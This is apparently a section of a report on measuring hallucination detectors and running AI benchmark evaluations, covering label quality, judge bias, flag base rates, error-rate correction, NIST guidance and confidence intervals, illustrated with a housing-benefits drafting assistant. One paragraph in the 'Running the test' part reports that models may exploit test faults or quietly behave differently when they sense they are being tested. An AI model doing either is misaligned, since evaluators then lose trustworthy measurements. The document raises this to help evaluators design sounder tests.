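Many earlier papers reported higher scores for detectors, partly because researchers used a poor method to decide which answers were hallucinated. They measured the overlap between each answer and a reference answer, usually with ROUGE, a family of measures designed for summaries. They commonly counted any answer with an overlap score below 0.3 as a hallucination.

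Suppose the question is who hears appeals, and the reference answer is "tribunal". The assistant answers, "An applicant can appeal the decision to the independent housing tribunal." Only one of the eleven words matches, so the ROUGE score is about 0.17 and the correct answer counts as a hallucination. Long answers are the most likely to be mislabeled this way, so a detector that simply gives them high hallucination scores will look accurate.

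*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much the choice of labels affects detectors' measured accuracy. The researchers had two open models answer questions from three public datasets, and scored six detectors twice, once with ROUGE labels and once with labels from GPT-4o-mini. In the worst case, the AUROC of a detector based on token probabilities fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini labels. They report this as a 45.9 per cent drop, but they calculated it relative to the lower score. Relative to the ROUGE score, the drop is about 31 per cent.

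The effect varied by model. The average score of semantic entropy rose slightly with Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.751 to 0.760, but fell with Mistral 7B, from 0.782 to 0.712.

To check the new labels, three people assessed 200 answers. They agreed with 74 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's hallucination labels and 40 per cent of ROUGE's. The researchers chose many answers on which the two methods conflicted, so both figures would probably be higher for ordinary answers. Even so, GPT-4o-mini is an imperfect reference for testing other detectors, because about a quarter of its hallucination labels were wrong on these difficult cases.

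Length remained a strong signal with the better labels. Incorrect answers tended to be longer, and the average length of several answers to the same question reached an AUROC of 0.72 with Llama and 0.71 with Mistral. Semantic entropy, which takes far more computation, reached 0.77 and 0.73. In another experiment, the researchers lengthened each answer by repeating its sentences. With ROUGE labels, the measured AUROC on one dataset rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

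This could mislead the housing agency after an update. If a new model writes longer drafts, a detector that responds to length will raise more flags even if the drafts contain no more errors. The agency can test for this by comparing the detector with a simple word count on its own labelled drafts. If the word count identifies errors nearly as well, the detector adds little.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reports another flaw in the tests. In four of the six collections it examined, the prompt contained both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. On one of them, HaluEval, a program that only compared the wording of the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98. A probe built for the paper scored 0.96 on HaluEval but 0.62 when a model wrote the answers freely.

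Their best result on freely written answers was about 0.91, from trained probes on HaluBench. This may also be inflated, because Volodichev and colleagues found that a simple word-based classifier could reach 0.84 on HaluBench without seeing the questions or documents. They therefore filtered the data before using it.

On RAGTruth, Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that most of the 22 methods they tested performed close to guessing. They write that all of them scored between 0.43 and 0.57, although their results table has one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. Azaria and Mitchell's probe scored 0.46 in this test, but 0.70 to 0.78 on the same collection in the comparison by Li and colleagues. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 items labelled by human experts, while Li and colleagues had their own models write new answers and GPT-4o-mini label them. A supplier could truthfully quote either result as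 the probe's score on RAGTruth.

### When people disagree about the labels

Human labels avoid some of these problems, but people often disagree about what counts as a hallucination. If the file says the applicant "stays with her son at weekends" and the draft says she "sometimes lives with her son", one reader may accept the paraphrase and another may not.

In *FaithBench* (2024), annotators labelled passages in summaries by ten language models as consistent, questionable, benign or hallucinated. Detectors reached only about 50 per cent accuracy, but the researchers had chosen articles on which existing detectors often disagreed. The figure therefore measures accuracy on difficult cases, and an agency should expect better results on a normal mix of drafts.

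Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It varies a lot:

- In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), two sets of labels for 300 short answers agreed 90 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.81. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it was 0.69.
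- In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), kappa was 0.46 for answers based on retrieved documents. The researchers had favoured answers that differed most from the reference, which made the task harder.

People agree even less about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov scored one annotator's marked passages as if they were a detector's output, against what most of the other annotators had marked. The annotator's average score was 0.29 out of 1 when only exact matches counted, and 0.65 when shared characters counted. A detector that marks words can't reasonably be expected to match people more closely than they match each other.

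Some apparent detector errors are mistakes in the labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check summaries from two older datasets. The models agreed with the original labels 86 to 89 per cent of the time. Two people then reviewed cases where the models and the label didn't all agree. When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers sided with the models 71 per cent of the time on one dataset and 87 per cent on the other.

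That is probably too favourable to the models. The reviewers, who were two of the researchers, could see the models' verdicts and explanations before deciding. If the reviewers disagreed, the case was settled by a majority vote in which the two models each had a vote. A fairer test would hide the models' answers until the reviewers had decided.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) found a related problem in tests with planted errors. It reviewed 25 answers that a judge had flagged even though they avoided the planted error. In 22, the judge had found a different, real error. Two others had the wrong label, and one was unclear. If the housing agency tests a detector by inserting false statements into drafts, it should therefore read the apparent false alarms before calculating specificity.

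Label errors can also change which detector ranks highest. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, which combines several datasets of claims and source documents. A checker with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4 on this benchmark at one four-hundredth of the cost. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) later corrected or removed doubtful labels in a collection of such claims, which changed the ranking of four closely matched checkers, including MiniCheck. MiniCheck also fell well behind larger models on claims that required complex reasoning. For the housing agency, such a checker might correctly assess "the applicant has savings of €6,500" but make mistakes on a finding that depends on a bank statement, an insurer's letter and a rule on pending payments.

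### New domains and languages

*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested detectors on the replies of mental health chatbots. Judges based on GPT models missed 90.7 per cent of the hallucinations in the paper's own dataset and 98.4 per cent in a public one. The sampling method SAC3 classified every reply as sound, so its accuracy of 86 to 90 per cent was simply the share of replies that were sound.

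The same researchers tested whether a judge model could find omissions, such as the insurance payment missing from one of the housing drafts. OpenAI's o3 caught all of them, but fewer than one in five of its flags were correct, so a caseworker would soon stop reading the flags.

Judges can also miss most errors in live use. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a judge monitoring AI agents that handled customers' transactions found only about 20 per cent of the kinds of defect that people identified. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

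Changing the language has a similar effect, especially for languages with little training text. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) tested a probe on HaluEval in four languages:

| Language | Probe's score with Mistral 7B | Best older method |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98.4 | 95.4 |
| French | 96.2 | 92.1 |
| Bangla | 89.1 | 78.4 |
| Amharic | 78.5 | 62.3 |

Hussain and Kantarcioglu could almost solve the HaluEval collection by comparing wording, so the high scores on it are doubtful. The drop in scores from English to Amharic is more informative, and it was larger for the older methods.

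Hallucination detectors work better when their training data includes the language they are used on. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) found large drops in performance when researchers used English-trained detectors on other languages, including Hindi and Urdu. A detector trained on all five languages in the study did nearly as well as one trained and tested in the same language. In *CrossHallu* (2026), detectors transferred better between English and Arabic with multilingual models than with models built mainly for Arabic.

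If the housing agency accepts letters in several languages, it should measure the detector's sensitivity and specificity for each language. If most files are in English, the average could hide that the detector misses most errors in Urdu files, and the affected applicants may also be the least able to challenge a wrong decision.

### Judges that favour their own answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), several models answered medical questions and then ranked the answers. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did. This is a reason for agencies not to use the same model to write drafts and judge them, even though many would find it convenient.

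Comparing rankings of the same answer is important, because a model that prefers its own answer might simply have written the best one. Hiding the models' names did not reduce the judges' bias toward their own answers, which was slightly smaller when they could see who had written each one. Removing the scoring instructions made no difference.

A judge may still be biased towards answers written by a different model from the same company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) examined panels in which no judge scored its own answers but some judges came from the same model family as the writer. It cites earlier findings that judges favour models similar to themselves, and that self-preference is linked to perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to the judge. A judge could therefore rate a fluent, familiar phrasing above an awkward one with the same content.

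These studies measured judges' preferences between answers, while an agency wants to know whether a judge misses hallucinations. The two are related, but a judge could rank its own draft too high and still notice an invented son. The agency can test the effect directly by having two judges from different companies check the same labelled drafts and comparing how many errors each one misses.

### Local labels and combined detectors

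These weaknesses make published accuracy figures a poor guide to how well a detector will perform on housing claims, though detectors can still be useful. The most reliable way to measure that performance is to label some of the agency's own drafts by hand and test the detector on them.

The labels can also improve the detector. In the mental health study, a method based on human expertise reached an F1 score of 0.717, against 0.169 for the GPT judges. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) gave judges examples of summaries that people had labelled, and the best judge reached a balanced accuracy of 84 per cent on the difficult FaithBench cases.

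*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to collect examples of errors in particular. It proves, in an idealised setting, that a detector can't generally succeed if it learns only from correct statements, but can if it also learns from statements labelled as false. The proof sets no limit on the number of examples, so it doesn't show how many an agency should collect.

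Local labels also let the agency choose the threshold at which a detector raises a flag. Adjusting the threshold helps only if the detector is less confident when it is wrong. GPT-6 Sol reported a confidence of at least 90 per cent in 88 per cent of its decisions, and these included 69 per cent of its errors. Raising the threshold would therefore remove few of its false alarms. Four of the decision models, including Perplexity's, were less overconfident than GPT-6 Sol, while GPT-6 Luna was slightly more so.

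Detectors can also be combined. Liu and colleagues tested a cascade, in which the most accurate decision model judges every item and the items with its least confident judgements go to another model. On RAGTruth, the cascade raised balanced accuracy from 82.7 to 84.6 per cent and beat GPT-6 Sol at a small fraction of its cost. The researchers chose the best settings on the same data they tested, but a check with separate data lowered the result by at most about half a point.

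On RAGTruth, a majority vote among three decision models did worse than the best of them alone, since two weaker models can outvote a strong one. On factual errors, voting raised the score by about one point. Combining detectors helps most when they make different mistakes. GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's model were both wrong on the same answer in only 4 per cent of RAGTruth cases, so they might complement each other well. But no combination will catch an outdated savings limit if the detectors all rely on last year's regulations.

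### What a flag is worth

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose the housing assistant writes 10,000 drafts and 3 per cent of them contain a hallucination. The agency's detector has a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent.

| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 255 | 970 | 1,225 |
| Not flagged | 45 | 8,730 | 8,775 |
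| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Only 255 of the 1,225 flags, or 21 per cent, identify a real error, and the detector misses another 45 errors. False alarms outnumber correct flags because far more drafts are sound than contain errors.

The detector is still useful. At 24 minutes per draft, as in the Section 3 example, checking the flagged drafts would take 490 hours and find 255 errors. Checking 1,225 randomly chosen drafts would take just as long and find about 37. But caseworkers who see four false alarms for every real error may start to dismiss the flags, or assume that any unflagged draft is correct.

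Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain far more hallucinations than normal use. In RAGTruth, 35 per cent of the answers tested were hallucinated. If the judges kept the same sensitivity and specificity on the housing drafts, their flags would be worth much less:

| Judge | Correct flags on RAGTruth | Correct flags if 3% of drafts are hallucinated | Flags per 10,000 drafts | Errors missed |
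|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 64% | 9% | 3,076 | 18 |
| Perplexity's decision model | 92% | 40% | 516 | 94 |

A supplier's claim that "92 per cent of our flags are correct" may be true and still not hold for the agency. The agency should instead ask for the detector's sensitivity and specificity, and combine them with its own error rate to calculate what share of flags would be correct.

### Correcting the flagged rate

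The detector in the example flagged 12.25 per cent of the drafts, four times the true error rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that researchers commonly report such raw rates as if the judge made no mistakes. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the two sources of flags, real errors and false alarms:

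flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the housing drafts, this is (0.1225 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.0225 / 0.75, or 3 per cent.

The formula needs accurate values, especially for specificity. If specificity is really 88 per cent, the same 1,225 flags imply a true error rate of about 0.3 per cent. At 92 per cent, the implied rate is 5.5 per cent, and at 87 per cent it is negative, which is impossible. Sensitivity matters less here, since lowering it from 85 to 75 per cent raises the result only from 3 to 3.5 per cent.

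An agency can't easily tell a specificity of 88 per cent from one of 90. If it measured 90 per cent on the 380 sound drafts in its test set of 400, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 87 to 93 per cent, and the corrected error rate anywhere from zero to nearly 7 per cent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the uncertainty also grows quickly as the denominator of the formula gets smaller, so the correction works poorly for weak detectors. It fails for the judge in *Catching One in Five* on the batch without flags, where the formula gives an error rate of zero or less despite 23 confirmed defects.

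Comparing two versions of an assistant is also risky, because the detector may not be equally accurate on both. Suppose an update reduces the true error rate from 3 to 2 per cent, but the new model's style lowers the detector's specificity from 90 to 88 per cent. The detector now flags 13.5 per cent of drafts. If the agency corrects this with the old specificity, it estimates an error rate of 4.6 per cent and wrongly concludes that the update increased errors. The agency has to measure sensitivity and specificity again whenever the model changes.

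Human-labelled tests suggest that a detector's error often varies with the system being checked. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic checkers misjudged the overall accuracy of different systems by inconsistent amounts, so subtracting the same error from every result wouldn't have corrected the comparison.

### Using a detector for a declared error rate

The EU AI Act requires the provider of the housing assistant to declare the assistant's accuracy. If the provider relies on a detector, it could derive at least three figures from the same 10,000 drafts. The detector flags 12.25 per cent of them. If caseworkers read every flagged draft and the provider counts only confirmed errors, the rate is 2.55 per cent, which omits the 45 errors the detector missed. The corrected rate is 3 per cent.

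Counting only confirmed errors rewards a bad detector, though it is the most tempting choice because a person has checked each error. A detector that caught only 20 per cent of the hallucinations would produce a declared error rate of 0.6 per cent for the same drafts.

The corrected rate is better, but a provider could still lower it by choosing a convenient specificity from within the margin of error. The provider should therefore fix the detector's sensitivity and specificity before counting the flags. Its declaration should state that a detector produced the figure and give both values, the drafts used to measure them and the resulting range for the error rate.

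A safer method is to have people read the flagged drafts and a random sample of the unflagged ones. If they find errors in about 0.5 per cent of the unflagged sample, the provider can estimate that roughly 45 of the 8,775 unflagged drafts are wrong and add them to the 255 confirmed errors. The provider doesn't have to assume anything about the detector's specificity, and a poor detector makes the estimate less precise without making the assistant look better.

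## Guidance on running and reporting evaluations, 2026

A declared error rate depends on the choice of test claims, the number of runs and how the provider calculates the margin of error, as well as on the quality of the detector. In 2026, NIST and an international group of government institutes published advice on these choices. The advice is voluntary, and much of it was still in draft late in the year.

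The draft NIST AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and grades the answers without a person judging each one. NIST wrote the draft mainly for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators, according to its January 2026 announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST concedes that such evaluations can't meet every objective, but considers them useful for organisations short of time, expertise or resources, a group that probably includes most housing agencies.

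The comment period closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. The document's number may change in the final version, since NIST numbered its November draft on "uplift" (how much AI improves people's ability to do a task) SP 2400-801, without the letters "AI".

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, consists of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It completed the document in July, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, for third-party evaluators who run existing tests on a model. The document doesn't cover building new tests, interpreting results or testing AI agents. The housing agency has to build a test from its own closed claims, so it can use only part of the advice.

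### Choosing a test

NIST's draft contains nine practices in three groups. Practice 1.1 is to define the evaluation's objective, and Practice 1.2 is to select benchmarks that meet it. The network adds that evaluators should write a precise definition of what they want to measure, list what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately. "Accuracy of housing assessments" would be too broad a definition. The agency needs separate results for wrong conclusions, unsupported findings, and omissions such as the missing insurance payment.

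According to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, France's evaluation institute suggests that evaluators limit this work by deciding which results would change their next step. If the agency would launch the assistant no matter what share of its citations were wrong, it has no reason to spend 160 hours checking them and should probably reconsider the launch.

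The network also recommends comparing the system with a baseline, such as human performance. An assistant that wrongly refuses 2 per cent of eligible claims is an improvement if caseworkers without it wrongly refuse 4 per cent, but a problem if they refuse only 0.5 per cent. Few agencies know their caseworkers' error rate, because they do not routinely decide the same claim twice.

Automatic grading can distort the choice of what to measure because, the network warns, it favours whatever a machine can score easily. At the housing agency, software can quickly compare "eligible" with "ineligible", but it is much harder to grade whether an applicant could understand the reasons for a refusal well enough to appeal. The agency might test only the conclusion and treat the result as a measure of the whole draft's quality.

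Civil rights groups think this early stage deserves more attention than NIST gave it. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other organisations write that the highest-stakes decisions are about what to measure. The alliance had tried out the draft by testing whether language models steer home buyers towards different areas based on race. It wants evaluators in housing and similar fields to test for disparate treatment, meaning different outputs for otherwise identical inputs, and for disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for one group. The metamorphic tests from Section 2 would cover disparate treatment. To test for disparate impact, the housing agency needs a separate error rate for each group, and therefore many more claims.

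The alliance also asks for lawyers and compliance staff to help set the objectives. That would be useful at the agency, where an engineer may not know that a refusal citing a repealed regulation can be overturned on appeal even if the applicant is ineligible.

### Keeping the answers away from the model

Practice 1.2 warns that test items can contaminate training data. The network recommends keeping the questions, the answers or both private. NIST now offers this as a service through *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, a voluntary programme that began in July 2026. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them on data they have never seen. According to its road map, NIST provides the data, metrics and scoring, so the results should be easier to compare than figures that developers calculate themselves.

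The programme is of little use to the housing agency so far. Its three initial tasks all involve image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST will add others, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions natural language processing among the plans. Even a good result on a text task would apply only to the model, not to the agency's search software, prompts and regulations.

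The agency can copy the arrangement on a small scale. A records office that has no part in building the assistant could hold the closed claims, run the final test and give the developers only the results. The office would first have to remove the old decision letter from every file, because otherwise the assistant could copy the conclusion from the letter and score well without applying the regulations.

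### Running the test

The second group of practices begins with the evaluation protocol, which sets out how the software presents each claim, queries the model and scores the result. NIST's design principles for the protocol include comparability, external validity and cost control, which can conflict. Identical prompts make two models easier to compare, but a prompt written for one may make the other perform worse than it would in use. The network recommends always keeping the scoring the same, and using the purpose of the test to decide whether to standardise the prompts.

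Developers can legitimately adjust a prompt to improve its results, but they can't then measure the improvement on the same claims they used to adjust it. Suppose they try 20 prompts on 400 claims, and each prompt has a true error rate of 5 per cent. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 will show an error rate of about 3 per cent by luck alone. Different prompts' results on the same claims are usually somewhat correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

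The network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and proposes dividing the items into three sets. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour on two to five items, adjust the prompts and settings on 70 to 80 per cent, and keep the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. With the agency's 400 claims, this split would leave only 80 to 120 for the final test, and even if the assistant made no errors on 100 claims, its true error rate could be almost 3 per cent. According to a footnote in the same document, the absolute size of the sets matters more than the percentages, so the agency would do better to adjust the assistant on 100 claims and keep 300 for the final test.

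Several settings can change the results without any change to the model's name:

- **Randomness.** Evaluators can set the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is, to zero, but outputs still vary. One cause is the way a supplier's servers process requests in batches.
- **Reasoning effort.** More computation per answer usually improves results and costs more. A test at high effort does not apply to an assistant that runs at low effort.
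- **The supplier's servers.** Two companies may offer the same model with different context lengths or with its weights stored at lower precision. A shorter context could cut off the end of a long case file.

Practice 2.2 covers the evaluation code, Practice 2.3 covers running the test and tracking results, and Practice 2.4 covers debugging. The network advises labelling each version of the code, starting with small runs, and keeping complete logs of the model and the LLM judge. Evaluators should then read transcripts, especially of failures. For example, if every draft for one month's claims ends mid-sentence, the cause is probably a length limit rather than the assistant's understanding of housing law.

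A model may also exploit a fault in the test, for example by finding the answers online. It may behave differently if something in the input suggests that it is being tested. The network notes that a model can do this without mentioning it in its output, and that measuring this unspoken awareness is an open research problem. Real files, with their stamps, bad scans and handwritten notes, should make a test harder to recognise than neat invented cases would.

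Evaluators should compare an LLM judge with human graders on a representative sample, since judges miss errors and raise false alarms. In NFHA's own test, staff who checked the raw data by hand found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. The alliance also points out that a supplier may withdraw the judge model, leaving the evaluator unable to repeat the test. The agency should keep enough human-labelled drafts to check a replacement judge.

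### How often to run each claim

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) focuses on inconsistent behavior, as in the two opposite drafts on the insurance payment. NIST's draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, because a single run can't show whether a system behaves consistently.

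They base this on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, usually AI agents that carried out tasks with software tools. They ran each task five times and used twelve metrics, grouped under four headings:

- Consistency is whether the system does the same thing under the same conditions.
- Robustness is how well it copes with rephrased instructions, altered data formats and technical faults.
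- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often it breaks set rules and how serious the consequences are.

Accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but the combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks, and newer models have since come out. The result is still a good reason to rerun consistency tests after an upgrade, even if the supplier shows that the new model is more accurate.

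For example, two assistants might each make errors on 20 of 400 claims per run, an error rate of 5 per cent. The first fails on the same 20 claims in all five runs. The second fails on a different 20 each time, so by the fifth run as many as 100 applicants have had a wrong draft. With the first assistant, the agency can look for what the 20 claims have in common, perhaps poor scans, and send such files directly to a caseworker.

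The Princeton researchers conclude that random failures, unlike fixed ones, don't permit targeted mitigation. That seems too strong for a drafting assistant. The agency could run the second assistant twice on every claim and send the claim to a caseworker without a draft whenever the two conclusions differ. If the errors are independent, both runs will be wrong on only 0.25 per cent of claims, and the conclusions will differ on 9.5 per cent. This procedure would catch none of the first assistant's errors, which are the same on every run. The Princeton argument is much stronger for an agent that transfers money or deletes files, because running a task twice may do the damage twice.

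How evaluators combine the runs also changes the score. Suppose the assistant reaches the right conclusion on a difficult claim 80 per cent of the time, and the agency runs it five times:

| What counts as success | Expected score |
|---|---|
| At least one run is right ("pass@5") | 99.97% |
| Most runs are right | 94% |
| The average run | 80% |
| All five runs are right | 33% |

Pass@5 is reasonable for a programmer who can test five suggestions and keep the one that works. A housing applicant gets one draft, so the average is the right score for accuracy. The share of claims with five right answers is a useful measure of consistency. A supplier who quotes only the top row may be honest, but the figure is almost meaningless for this use.

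### What a test of 300 drafts can show

The network asks evaluators to report uncertainty, for instance with confidence intervals, and Practice 3.1 in NIST's draft covers the same subject. Suppose the agency keeps 300 claims for the final test and finds errors in six drafts, a rate of 2 per cent. The simplest margin of error is based on the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of drafts. The standard error here is 0.8 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, from 0.4 to 3.6 per cent.

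This formula works poorly when errors are rare, because the uncertainty isn't symmetrical. The true rate can't be below zero, but it can be well above 2 per cent. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, allows for this:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.02, n = 300 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.3 per cent. As Section 3 explained, the EU AI Act doesn't settle whether such a result meets a 2 per cent limit.

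As Section 2 explained, 300 drafts without an error would rule out only error rates above about 1 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of drafts. Reporting separate results for each group, as NFHA wants, therefore requires many more drafts. If 30 of the 300 claims come from Urdu-speaking applicants and none of those drafts contains an error, the error rate for that group could still be almost 10 per cent.

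#### Claims that come in groups

These calculations assume that each draft is independent evidence. Suppose the agency instead took ten claims from each of 30 local offices. If one office has a bad scanner, several of its drafts may contain errors for the same reason, and the tenth draft from that office adds less information than the first.

Statisticians describe the similarity within groups with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if drafts from the same office are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are all right or all wrong together. For groups of m drafts, the effective number is

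n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 300 drafts in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 300 / 2.8, or about 107. Six errors still give an observed rate of 2 per cent, but the interval now runs from about 0.6 to 6.8 per cent. If there were no errors, the agency could rule out only rates above 2.8 per cent. It would need 840 drafts in groups of ten to learn as much as from 300 independent ones. Choosing claims at random from the whole agency would require far fewer drafts.

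Repeated runs of the same claim also form a group, and the drafts within it are usually very similar. Running 30 claims ten times each produces 300 drafts, but if the correlation between runs of the same claim is 0.8, they provide only about as much information as 37 independent drafts. A provider that reports "300 test drafts" should therefore also state how many different claims they came from.

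#### Comparing two versions

Small differences between versions take large tests to detect. The network recommends power analysis, which calculates how many items a test needs to detect a difference of a given size. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, the agency needs about 370 separate claims for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing an error rate of 2 per cent from one of 6 per cent. To distinguish 2 per cent from 3 per cent, it needs about 3,800 for each version.

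Running both versions on the same claims generally reduces these numbers, because both then face the same difficult claims. Even so, an agency with 300 test claims will notice when an update makes the assistant much worse but may miss a rise in the error rate by half, such as from 2 to 3 per cent. If the agency decides 10,000 claims a year, that rise means 100 more wrong drafts a year.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

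A margin of error also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all questions similar to them. The housing agency already knows the answers to its closed claims, so it is interested in generalised accuracy.

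The best estimate may be the same for the 300 test claims and for future claims, but the uncertainty differs. If the agency cares only about the test claims, the only uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers, and the agency can make this as small as it likes by running each claim more times. If it wants to know about future claims, it also has to allow for the chance that these 300 were unusually easy or difficult, an uncertainty that more runs don't reduce.

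Suppose the assistant always gets 90 per cent of claims right and gets the other 10 per cent right half the time. Its accuracy is 95 per cent. The variation in the chance of success from claim to claim is 0.0225, and the average variation within a claim is 0.025. For n claims with k runs each, the standard errors are

benchmark accuracy: √(0.025 / nk)

generalised accuracy: √(0.0225 / n + 0.025 / nk)

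With 300 claims, the 95 per cent margins are:

| Runs per claim | Margin for these 300 claims | Margin for similar claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.8 points | ±2.5 points |
| 5 | ±0.8 points | ±1.9 points |
| 20 | ±0.4 points | ±1.7 points |

Running each claim twenty times would let a supplier advertise a margin of 0.4 points, although the margin for next month's claims is more than four times as large. Running 1,500 different claims once each would reduce the margin for next month's claims to about 1.1 points and take no more computing than running 300 claims five times, but the senior caseworkers who agree on the right answers would have much more work to do. A sensible compromise is to run as many different claims as possible once, and a smaller random sample five times to measure consistency.

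NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains how evaluators often overstate the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. Many calculate the standard error of the average score by dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. This gives a valid interval for generalised accuracy but one that is too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without good evidence that they differ on similar questions. League tables of models rarely specify which of the two kinds of accuracy they compare.

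#### Mixed models

Keller and colleagues also demonstrate generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the probability p that a system answers a question correctly follows from the system's ability and the question's difficulty:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A system with an ability of 3 has a 95 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 50 per cent chance for one of difficulty 3. The statistical model is called "mixed" because it estimates a fixed ability for each system but treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. It uses all the answers together, so it can often estimate generalised accuracy more precisely than a simple average.

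The researchers applied the method to 22 language models on three public benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual questions). On GPQA-Diamond, the estimated accuracies were similar to the simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. Chemistry questions were especially difficult for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions the models got wrong. An agency that fills its test with claims its caseworkers find difficult could therefore miss the ones that are difficult for the assistant.

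The method also separates inconsistency from differences between questions. Models averaged about 83 per cent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one with logical arguments to check. They tended to get the same table questions right or wrong every time, but their answers to the same argument question varied more. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to report this distinction, and here an ordinary statistical analysis of repeated runs reveals it.

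Mixed models need more assumptions than averages, such as how difficulty is distributed across questions. Evaluators can check some of these against the data, which NIST considers an advantage because a failed check may expose a fault in the benchmark. For a single housing assistant, an average with a correct interval is probably enough. No statistical model can make last autumn's claims representative of claims under January's new savings limit, because the two sets are not "similar questions" in the relevant sense.

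### Scores that reward guessing

Plain accuracy scores both wrong answers and abstentions as zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this encourages models to guess. A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Developers who train and select models for high scores will therefore tend to get models that guess. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks examined in the paper gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

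They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only if p, the probability of being right, is greater than t, the confidence threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 points at 75 per cent and 9 points at 90 per cent. A model with well-calibrated confidence therefore gets the best expected score by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold.

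The penalty can reverse a ranking. Suppose the housing agency tests two assistants on 1,000 claims:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 850 |
| Wrong | 100 | 20 |
| Abstained | 0 | 130 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Score, wrong answers cost 1 point | 800 | 830 |
| Score, wrong answers cost 3 points | 600 | 790 |

Assistant A is more accurate, but B scores higher if each wrong draft is penalized by more than 0.625 points. With B, caseworkers have 130 more claims to assess themselves but receive 80 fewer wrong drafts. Most agencies should prefer B, because a wrong draft can lead to an eligible family losing its rent assistance.

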